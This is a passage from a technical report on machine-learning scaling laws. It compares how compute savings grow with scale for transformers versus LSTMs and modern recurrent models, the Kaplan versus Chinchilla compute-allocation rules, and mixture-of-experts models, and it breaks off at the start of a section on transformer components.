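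The LSTM curve also covers only about one order of magnitude in compute, and the multiplier of 365 relies on extrapolating it by another five. There is good evidence that transformers beat LSTMs at every scale in the experiment, and the gap very likely grew within that range. The size of the gap at 2023 compute is much less certain.

### Earlier evidence from speech and other architectures

Droppo and Elibol had already found that, in speech, loss fell faster with compute for transformers than for LSTMs. They trained networks on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next tenth of a second of sound. Both architectures approached the same loss floor of 0.306, but doubling the compute cut the loss above that floor by 12.7 percent for transformers (an exponent of 0.197) and 10.9 percent for LSTMs (0.167). LSTMs were better at small sizes, and transformers overtook them only as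 the models grew.

With these exponents, the transformer's multiplier would grow by a factor of 1.4 with every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.9 in the experiment on web text. The LSTMs in the speech study became deeper as they became wider, which may be one reason for the slower growth, although the data and the measure of loss also differed. Droppo and Elibol used one learning-rate schedule for all their models, so unequal tuning could also have affected the slopes.

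The ranking of other architectures can also change with scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, none of them an LSTM, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer wasn't always the best at a given size, but it improved the most as compute grew. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard one at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49).

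Designs with restricted access to earlier text did especially badly at scale. Lightweight convolutions, which combine only nearby tokens, nearly matched the transformer at the smallest size, with a loss of 2.50. At the largest size, their loss was 1.75 against the transformer's 1.49, even though they used more compute. Performer replaces exact attention with an approximation whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Increasing the parameter count from about 220 million to about 740 million cut the transformer's loss by 8.4 percent but Performer's by only 2.7 percent.

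These results fit the idea that access to the whole text matters more in larger models. But Tay and colleagues trained every design for the same number of steps with the same optimizer and type of learning-rate schedule, which they took from earlier work on transformers. Some of the other designs might have scaled better with settings tuned for them.

### Modern recurrent models

Unlike the LSTM, newer recurrent networks store a matrix instead of a list of numbers, stack many layers, and can process a training text in parallel. One example is Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent network in the memory test above. Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Merrill and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model has a memory of about 550,000 numbers, compared with 768 for the widest LSTM in the scaling experiment.

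If a fixed-size memory were enough to lower the exponent, these networks should also fall behind as compute grows. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, tested this for xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. They trained 672 models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly a million times the compute of the largest LSTM run above. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. At 220 tokens per parameter, they were 0.047 and 0.048.

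These exponents are lower than those in the LSTM experiment partly because Beck and colleagues fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor, so they can be compared only within each row of the table. The last column, calculated from the formula for f(C), shows how much the transformer's multiplier over the recurrent model changes with each tenfold increase in the recurrent model's compute.

| Comparison | Recurrent exponent | Transformer exponent | Change in the transformer's multiplier |
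|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, web text (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.067 | 0.093 | × 1.9 |
| LSTM, speech (Droppo and Elibol) | 0.167 | 0.197 | × 1.4 |
| xLSTM, web text, 22 tokens per parameter (Beck and colleagues) | 0.047 | 0.050 | × 1.15 |

At face value, the transformer still slightly narrows the gap with xLSTM as compute increases, but xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute level in the study. Its advantage comes mostly from processing text with less compute. The best models of both kinds had about the same loss for a given number of parameters. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, however, attention takes up a considerable share of a transformer's compute, and xLSTM can use that compute for a larger model. The advantage therefore depends on sequence length, and it grew when Beck and colleagues increased the length from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

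The comparison may somewhat favor xLSTM. Both architectures used a training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model, and some of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. But better tuning would have to change the slope of the transformer's scaling curve, not just its level, to give it a growing advantage like the one it had over the LSTM.

Merrill and colleagues compared a transformer, a purely recurrent network (Gated DeltaNet) and a hybrid of the two in which every fourth layer uses attention. They trained each at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted a Chinchilla-style scaling law. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable, but the uncertainty was wide enough that the recurrent network could still have a moderate disadvantage. The central estimates imply compute exponents of about 0.115 for the transformer, 0.111 for the hybrid and 0.101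 for the recurrent network.

The same fits nevertheless predict that both recurrent designs' compute savings over the transformer will grow with scale. Because the recurrent designs have lower fitted exponents, their savings can grow only if their fitted loss floors are lower too, and the data don't clearly show that architecture changes the floor. At 10²² FLOP, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 below the transformer's, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.14 below to 0.06 above.

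When Merrill and colleagues fixed all exponents at 0.22, the clearest difference was in the data coefficient, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. On its own, this difference would reduce the number of tokens needed by a factor of about 1.8 at every scale. With the exponents fixed, the coefficients cannot show a gain that grows with scale, so a direct comparison at large scale is more informative. Their 7-billion-parameter hybrid reached the same loss on web text as the earlier Olmo 3 transformer with 35 percent fewer tokens, a multiplier of about 1.5 at more than 10²³ FLOP. The hybrid's recurrent layers replaced attention layers that covered only the last 4,096 tokens, so it lost little long-range access.

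They also extend the theory that traces the exponent to how common different skills are in text. In their version, an architecture that cannot represent a skill compactly needs more parameters and examples to approximate it, so a more capable architecture has lower coefficients, and perhaps a lower floor, but the same exponent. One of their own results fits this poorly, because removing the feature that is supposed to let Gated DeltaNet represent more skills hardly changed its scaling.

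Two architectures can have similar exponents for average loss even when one is worse at recall. In *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025), purely recurrent models still did worse than transformers on tasks that require finding exact details in a text, while a hybrid model nearly matched them. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on exact recall, so weak recall may raise the average loss only slightly.

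Evidence from modern models makes it unlikely that recurrence itself causes the large exponent gap. The old LSTM's tiny memory may be responsible, in which case the growth in the gain is real and could continue far beyond the measured range. If the cause is instead the LSTM's single layer or its tuning, a better LSTM would have a steeper curve and the multiplier of 365 would shrink. Training deeper LSTMs with larger memories, and tuning them at every size, could separate these explanations. The original experiment took only three days on eight V100s, an older chip, so a large laboratory could easily run one with a hundred times the compute.

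## Splitting compute between parameters and data: the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

Compute savings can also grow with scale when the architecture and the optimizer stay the same. Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2022 the Chinchilla rule for this choice replaced the Kaplan rule. Switching to it saves almost no compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones.

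### The two rules

Kaplan and colleagues published the older rule in 2020. They found that the best number of parameters grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, so the number of tokens grows as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found instead that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means 3.2 times as many of each. They trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the parameter exponent in three ways. Picking the best run at each compute level gave 0.50. Finding the model size with the lowest loss at each of nine fixed compute budgets gave 0.49. Fitting the loss formula with separate terms for parameters and data gave 0.46.

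"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" then tested the rule on a large model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and did better on a wide range of tests.

The loss formula shows when the ratio of tokens to parameters should stay constant. At the best split, adding 1 percent more parameters lowers the loss as much as adding 1 percent more tokens, so

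αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives

D/N ∝ C^((α − β)/(α + β))

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio is nearly constant because the fitted values of α and β are nearly equal.

### How much the newer rule saves

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving by assuming that the Chinchilla loss formula is true and that a developer follows the Kaplan rule anyway. In FLOP, parameters and tokens, the Kaplan rule is

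N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Putting these values into the formula gives the loss L that the developer would reach. With the best split, reaching the same loss takes only

5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

The compute multiplier M(C) is C divided by this amount. It is a gain function, with C as the old rule's budget.

At 10²² FLOP, for example, the Kaplan rule gives a model of 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. Its reducible loss is 0.54, of which 0.10 comes from the limited number of parameters and 0.44 from the limited amount of text. The best split would reach the same loss with 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the multiplier is 3.4.

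| Budget (FLOP) | Parameters (Kaplan rule) | Tokens (Kaplan rule) | Tokens per parameter | M(C), published constants | M(C), refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million | 960 million | 560 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million | 3.3 billion | 67 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 40 billion | 1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 0.12 | 18 | 7.8 |
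| 10²⁶ | 34 trillion | 480 billion | 0.014 | 130 | 39 |

The two rules give the same model size at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Near that budget, even a clearly wrong model size wastes little compute, because the loss changes slowly around its minimum. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the Kaplan model is 2.2 times too large, but the multiplier is only 1.2. The largest models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, about the size their rule gives for this budget, so the error in their rule would have been hard to notice within the range they tested.

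At 10²⁴ FLOP, the Kaplan model is 29 times too large, and the shortage of text accounts for almost all of its reducible loss. That part of the loss falls only as C^−0.076, while the loss under the best split falls as C^−0.154. The multiplier therefore approaches a power law and eventually grows about tenfold with every hundredfold increase in compute. This growth comes entirely from training the same architecture on too little text, although it resembles the effect of an exponent gap between two architectures.

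The multiplier of 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP is less meaningful because Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of N, while the Chinchilla formula includes it. This difference matters a lot in a model this small.

The last column uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the original runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. It found that the original constants fit the data badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the original fitting procedure stopped too early. The original constants also imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted ones imply about 20, which matches Chinchilla itself. With the refitted constants, the multiplier at 10²⁴ FLOP falls by more than half.

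Neither column is reliable at the largest budgets, where the Kaplan rule gives far less than one token per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were unusually high and the formula fitted them poorly. If large models behaved the same way, the Kaplan rule would perform even worse than the formula predicts.

### Did developers follow the Kaplan rule?

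M(C) measures a historical gain only if developers used the Kaplan rule, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models outsiders don't know whether they did. The published sizes suggest that developers favored parameters over data, as the rule does, but less strongly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. For that budget the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Even Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, was about half the size the rule gives for its budget.

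At GPT-3's compute budget, M(C) is 11 with the published constants and 5.5 with the refitted ones. Using GPT-3's actual size and data in the same formulas lowers the saving to 3.0 and 1.6, respectively. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.7 to the change of rule at 2023 compute. That estimate is therefore probably too high, especially since the refitted constants alone reduce it to 2.4.

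### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run, and Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model. When they evaluated a run early, its learning rate had hardly begun to fall, so the run looked worse than one planned for that length.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that it accounts for little of the error. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, starting with a setup close to the original and then correcting one problem at a time. The table gives the exponent for parameters on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

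| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.835 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to the length of each run | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the count underestimates compute by about 10 percent in the larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest. Small models are therefore counted as much smaller than they are, so model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

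Warm-up is the opening stage of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For many small models, that was more than the whole run should have used. The extra tokens needed to finish the warm-up made these models seem to need more data than they did. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the warm-up length to one token per parameter.

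The batch size caused a similar problem. With about 524,000 tokens in every batch, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of AdamW's averaging settings for each model size, and the exponent fell to almost exactly 0.5. They used no learning-rate decay, so decay can't be necessary for the Chinchilla rule.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two rules to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embedding parameters out of their counts. As a transformer gets wider and proportionally deeper, the parameters in its layers grow with the cube of the width, but the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width. Pearce and Song removed the embedding parameters from the Chinchilla formula and simulated models in the size range that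 Kaplan and colleagues had used. This gave an exponent of 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two explanations are mostly compatible. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, and got 0.73 only after correcting for their fixed batch size. Pearce and Song explain the corrected value, while Porian and colleagues explain both. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old way of counting and the long warm-up, they got 0.717. It is still unclear how much of that is due to counting alone, but both studies support the Chinchilla rule.

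These errors matter less as models grow, because the last layer takes a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warm-up takes up little of the run, and the loss depends less on exact settings. In experiments by Porian and colleagues, shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets but barely changed it at the largest. The errors raised the loss or distorted the compute count mainly at the small end of the range, which tilted the fitted line. They did damage because developers extrapolated that line to plan runs thousands of times larger.

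Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their scaling laws would conflict at large scale. Their results on overfitting implied that data should grow as C^0.54, twice the exponent in their rule. At about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the loss they predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss achievable with the amount of text the rule prescribed. They concluded that their scaling laws must break down at or before that point, though they thought it could be ten times higher or lower. They also speculated that it might mark the best performance a transformer could reach. GPT-3, released the same year, used more than a third of that compute.

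### How stable is the optimal split?

The Chinchilla rule also depends on choices made in small experiments. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) trained 22 models of up to 2 billion parameters with many combinations of width and depth. The parameter exponent ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on which checkpoints were used and how they were fitted. With each tenfold increase in compute, the best number of tokens per parameter rises by about 20 percent if the exponent is 0.46 and falls by about 75 percent if it is 0.80.

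The value of 0.80 deserves little weight, because it comes only from checkpoints after 120 billion tokens. By then even the largest models had seen about 60 tokens per parameter, so the fit contains few runs near the optimum. But smaller changes also affect the exponent, which rose from 0.51 to 0.61 when McLeish and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data using only five model sizes.

A wider range of ratios would help. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests whether 24 published experiments covered enough different ratios to support extrapolation, and 13 fail. The choice of formula also matters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits the same runs with a standard Chinchilla formula and with one that also includes batch size, and the two agree on the best model size only over a small range of compute.

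Even a constant ratio of tokens to parameters may not be 20 for every tokenizer, because tokenizers differ in how much text they put into one token. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of bytes of text per parameter is stable across tokenizers, so a developer who switches to longer tokens should use fewer tokens per parameter.

The main open question is whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant at large scale. Liu and Gore analysed Farseer, a large set of training runs, and found that the best model size grows as C^0.5, as in the Chinchilla rule. *Skaling* (2026) also uses Farseer data, but finds that the best ratio falls as compute grows. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times beyond the range of the data, it gives a ratio of 20 to 40, whereas a Chinchilla formula fitted to the same data gives about 380.

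A disagreement this large would still waste much less compute than the Kaplan rule did in theory. According to the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, training with 10 to 20 times too many tokens per parameter takes about 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as needed. Developers often choose to use the extra compute to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

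## Mixture-of-experts models: does the advantage grow or vanish?

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so its training compute rises in proportion to its parameter count, as in the rule C ≈ 6ND. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its total size can grow without a proportional increase in compute. Published estimates of its compute multiplier over a dense model range from about 2 to more than 40. Researchers have disagreed about whether the gain grows with scale or eventually disappears.

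### How an MoE model works

Each layer of a standard transformer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward blocks process each token separately, hold most of the parameters and use most of the compute. An MoE model replaces some or all of them with sets of parallel blocks, called experts, and adds a small router to each set.

The router multiplies the list of numbers that represents a token by a matrix to get a score for each expert. The layer then runs only the experts with the highest scores, weights their outputs by those scores and adds them up. Developers usually also train the router to spread tokens evenly, because an expert that receives few tokens learns little.

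Suppose a feed-forward block has 10 million parameters. With 64 experts of that size and one active per token, the layer stores 640 million parameters, but each token still passes through only 10 million, plus the router. The model's total parameters therefore rise while its active parameters, those that one token uses, stay the same. Training compute depends on the active ones:

C ≈ 6 × N_active × D

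The extra parameters raise the model's capacity because different tokens can use different experts. For example, one expert can specialise in computer code without taking up parameters that another uses for French.

Two numbers describe most designs. The activation ratio is the share of experts active for a token, which is 1/64 in this example. Granularity measures how finely a design divides its experts. Splitting every expert in half and activating twice as many doubles the granularity but doesn't change the number of total or active parameters, except in the router.

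*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) illustrates the benefit with text on three topics in three languages. If each token can use only one expert, covering every combination takes nine experts. If it can use two smaller ones, six are enough, one for each topic and one for each language.

### Efficiency leverage

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group call the compute multiplier of an MoE model over a dense one "efficiency leverage". They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, using budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

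The researchers first looked for the best learning rate, batch size and model size at each compute budget, separately for dense and MoE models. MoE models did better with fewer active parameters, more text and larger batches, since each expert learns from only part of a batch. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the fitted rules give an optimum of about 34 billion training tokens for an MoE model and 22 billion for a dense one. In the main experiments, every model trained on more than three times its optimal number of tokens, to imitate the overtraining common in practice.

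Tian and colleagues then kept the compute per token fixed and added experts, which lowered the activation ratio to as little as 0.8 percent. The loss fell at every budget. Finer experts helped up to a granularity of about 12, after which the loss rose again. Leverage grew with compute in every MoE design they tested. Their fitted law combines the three effects:

EL = Â^(α + β log₂G + γ (log₂G)²), with α = a + d log₁₀C

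G is the granularity, defined as twice the model's width divided by the expert's width. Â is the activation ratio plus a constant of about 0.0163, which limits the gain from extreme sparsity. The other fitted values are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167.

For an activation ratio of 3.1 percent and a granularity of 12 at 10²² FLOP, Â is 0.0473 and α is 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.444. The granularity terms add −0.205, so the exponent is −0.649, and

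EL = 0.0473^(−0.649) ≈ 7.2

The same design has a leverage of 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The table gives values from the law for other activation ratios, all with a granularity of 12.

| Activation ratio | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Growth per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | × 1.16 |
| 3.1% | 2.9 | 4.6 | 7.2 | × 1.26 |
| 0.8% | 3.6 | 6.3 | 11 | × 1.33 |

The gain grows faster in sparser models partly because the formula puts compute in the exponent of the activation ratio. The last budget column extrapolates to about 30 times the compute of the largest runs used to fit the law.

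Tian and colleagues tested the prediction of about 7 by training an MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters but activates only 0.85 billion, so it used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 3.7 × 10²² for the dense model. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other.

The paper is inconsistent about which model was ahead. Its introduction reports a lower final loss for the MoE model, but its results section describes the MoE model as nearly matching the dense one. By the Chinchilla formula, making the dense model about 14 percent smaller would raise its loss by 0.01. If the MoE model was behind by that much, the multiplier was about 6 instead of 7. Both values are well above the law's estimate for 10²⁰ FLOP, which supports the multiplier growing with scale, but this evidence comes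 from only one pair of runs.

Despite their equal loss, the two models differed in ability on some tests. Ling-mini-beta had the higher average across all benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0), but it scored 35.7 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where the dense model scored 48.0. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same pretraining loss, and they suspect that the smaller amount of compute per token is responsible. However, Ling-mini-beta did better than the dense model on reading comprehension, so the weakness doesn't always affect the same tasks.

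### Why earlier studies disagreed

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, found that the gain fades. They trained 168 models, including dense ones, with three ways of assigning tokens to experts. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where N is the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. The negative coefficient b means that more experts lower the loss, while the positive coefficient c means that they help less as the model grows. For the best routing method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. Ten times as many experts would then lower the loss by about 8 percent at 100 million active parameters, but by only 2 percent at 100 billion.

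With these rounded values, the benefit reaches zero at log₁₀N = −b/c = 12, or a trillion active parameters. The published cutoff is 937 billion. The cutoffs for the other two routing methods are 85 billion and 83 billion.

All these models trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever their size. A model with 15 million active parameters therefore had about 8,700 tokens per active parameter, while one at the cutoff of 937 billion would have only 0.14. The law thus describes what happens when models grow but the amount of training text stays fixed. Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoffs depended heavily on the number of tokens and would probably rise with longer training.

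Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let both the training length and the size of the experts vary. They trained more than 100 models, using MoE models with 64 times as many feed-forward parameters as each token used, and fitted

L = c + (g/G^γ + a) / N^α + b / D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters, and finer experts reduce the part of the loss that depends on model size. In this fit, a dense model needs 20 times as much compute to match an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, and more than 40 times as much to match one trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP.

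The growth in that factor is extrapolated far beyond the largest model in the study, which had 3.7 billion total parameters. It also depends on a small difference between exponents. The coefficients imply that reducible loss falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.0645 for MoE models and 0.0633 for dense ones. Some of the growth also comes from using finer experts at larger budgets. When calculated from the published, rounded coefficients, the multiplier still grows, from about 19 at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to 28 at 5 × 10²⁵, but rounding alone can account for much of the difference between 28 and 40.

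Krajewski and colleagues attribute the fading gain in the earlier study to too little training, because MoE models need more text before they become competitive. Their fit is weak evidence for this, since its data term already favours the MoE model after about 1,300 tokens. Direct comparisons are more convincing. In the Ant Group experiment, the dense model's loss fell faster at first, but the MoE model later caught up.

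*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found the same pattern in much smaller models. With 20 million active parameters, MoE models did worse than dense ones when trained on 400 million tokens, the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends, but better when trained on 2 billion. By the 6ND rule, these runs took about 5 × 10¹⁶ and 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. MoE models with 10 million active parameters also beat dense ones once they were trained on 20 times the recommended amount of text. A laboratory that tested MoE only in short runs at this scale could wrongly reject it. Extending the Ant Group law down to 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP would also be misleading, because it gives a multiplier of about 2 for its recommended design, even though the MoE models did worse there.

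A later formula allows for both results. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted dense and MoE models together, using more than 280 training runs:

L = a Ê^δ N^(μ + γ ln Ê) + b Ê^ω D^(ν + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is again the number of active parameters, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted when that number is very small or very large. Because the number of experts affects the exponents of both N and D, the formula can describe a gain that shrinks as the model grows on a fixed amount of text and grows as a model of fixed size is trained on more text. When Ludziejewski and colleagues chose the best combination of model size and text for each compute budget, the compute savings from MoE increased with scale. In their fit, the best amount of text at 10²² FLOP is 137 billion tokens for a model with 32 experts and 89 billion for a dense one.

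### How large is the gain?

Even the studies that find a growing gain differ in their estimates of its size. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the Ant Group law gives a gain of 4.6 for its recommended design, while Krajewski and colleagues estimate 20. Their older study used a sparser design, but this explains little of the difference, because the Ant Group law gives only about 5.5 at the same activation ratio, 1/64.

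Tian and colleagues also cite tuning, since they adjusted their hyperparameters to each compute budget and the older study used the same ones throughout. If those fixed hyperparameters suited the dense models less well than the mixture-of-experts models, they would have inflated the older study's multiplier. The Ant Group estimate therefore deserves more weight, especially since a separate pair of larger runs roughly confirmed it. In both estimates, the multiplier grows much more slowly than the transformer's gain over the LSTM, which rose by a factor of 1.9 with each tenfold increase in compute.

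*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the advantage to grow slowly. In its analysis, MoE models have the same scaling exponents as dense models when size is measured by active parameters, and adding experts mainly changes the coefficients. Equal exponents would keep the compute multiplier constant as scale increases. The exponents fitted in the older study differ by only about 2 percent, so the theory could be nearly right, but the Ant Group results imply a larger difference.

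In their reconstruction of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant multiplier of 2 for MoE models. They did not train MoE models, because routing and load balancing are hard to study in small models, so they took the figure from earlier comparisons. One of these comparisons, on image models, found slightly less than 2, and another suggested substantially less. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might make the gain depend on scale. Forethought argues that the gain does depend on scale and that 2 is probably too low.

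People may disagree partly because they mean different designs by MoE. With a quarter of the experts active and a granularity of 2, the Ant Group law gives a multiplier of about 2 at 10²² FLOP. Tian and colleagues mention DeepSeekMoE, which activates 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, 2.5 times as many as it activates. A multiplier of 2 is therefore reasonable for a moderately sparse model, but too low for one that activates only a few percent of its experts.

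Developers now train very sparse models at much larger scales than these experiments. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training used about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,300 tokens per active parameter. The Ant Group law would predict a multiplier of about 12 at this budget for an activation ratio of 3 percent and a granularity of 12. Checking this prediction would be expensive because it would take a dense run of roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

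### Gains under a memory limit

Every multiplier so far comes from a comparison that doesn't limit the MoE model's total parameters. At two bytes per parameter, Trinity Large takes up 800 gigabytes, while a dense model with the same number of active parameters would need 26 gigabytes. A fair comparison for someone with limited memory would give both models the same total size.

Ludziejewski and colleagues made this comparison with models of 1.1 billion total parameters. The MoE model with two experts used 36 percent less compute per token than the dense model, and the one with four experts used 61 percent less, so both could train on more text with the same compute budget. The MoE models reached a lower loss even when the dense model had trained well past its compute-optimal length.

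*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Xuyang Li et al., 2025) also held the amount of data equal. MoE models still outperformed dense ones if their activation ratio was in a suitable range. They needed more tokens, which reusing text supplied. However, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when training text repeats.

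A fixed memory limit reverses the trend with scale. The table gives the best number of experts for models that must run within a given memory limit, according to the fit by Ludziejewski and colleagues.

| Training budget (FLOP) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

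If the total size can't grow, a developer with more compute can only train on more text or make more of the parameters active. More text brings diminishing returns, so at some point it is better to activate all of them, which means training a dense model. In their experiments, Abnar and colleagues likewise found that the best share of inactive parameters fell as compute grew if the total size stayed fixed, but that sparser models did better at every budget if it could grow.

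The gain from MoE can therefore grow with compute for a lab that also adds memory, but disappear for a developer whose model must fit on one chip.

### Communication and training time

FLOP counts also leave out the time spent moving data. The experts of a large MoE model sit on many different chips, so each layer has to send tokens to the right chips and collect the results, and the chips may have to wait. Finer experts also increase routing overhead. In a test by Krajewski and colleagues on a small model, raising the granularity from 8 to 16 made training slower overall because the added overhead outweighed the benefit.

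Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, include these costs in the choice of design. They start with the operations a cluster could perform at full speed and multiply by the fraction it actually spends on the model's own calculations, which depends on the design:

usable compute = peak compute × utilisation × share of time spent training

With a fixed budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, their fitted loss kept falling up to the sparsest design they considered, in which 98.5 percent of the parameters are inactive for each token. But a cluster of four machines with Nvidia B200 chips couldn't perform that many operations in five days when training such a sparse model. When they fixed the machines and the time instead, a less sparse design had the lowest loss, 0.031 below that of the sparsest. On the Chinchilla curve, lowering the loss by that much takes about 1.5 times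 the compute.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained models with up to 250 billion total parameters. The designs with lower loss for a given number of FLOP had higher loss for a given amount of hardware time.

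## Transformer components: constant gains and changes that keep large runs stable

Today's transformers differ from the 2017 original in many small ways besides mixture of experts. Most of these changes save a modest amount of compute, and the saving seems to be about the same at every scale. Others save almost nothing in a small run but keep a large one from failing, a benefit that a compute multiplier doesn't measure well.

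### What the components do

A transformer passes each token's list of numbers through a stack of blocks, and each block adds its output to the list. Normalization rescales the list to a standard size. The original transformer normalized the sum after each block (post-normalization). Most current models normalize only the copy that enters the block (pre-normalization), so the list itself passes from the first layer to the last without being rescaled. Many also use RMSNorm, a simpler version of normalization that doesn't subtract the mean.

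Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model needs information about each token's position. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sine waves to each token. Rotary position encoding instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. When attention compares a query at position 12 with a key at position 7, the result depends on their positions only through the distance between them, which is 5.

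SwiGLU changes the feed-forward block. An ordinary block multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as GeLU. SwiGLU computes two matrix products, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies it by the other, so that one acts as an adjustable gate on the other. Learning-rate schedules differ mainly in how the rate falls after the warm-up, for example along a cosine curve or a straight line.

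### What each component saves

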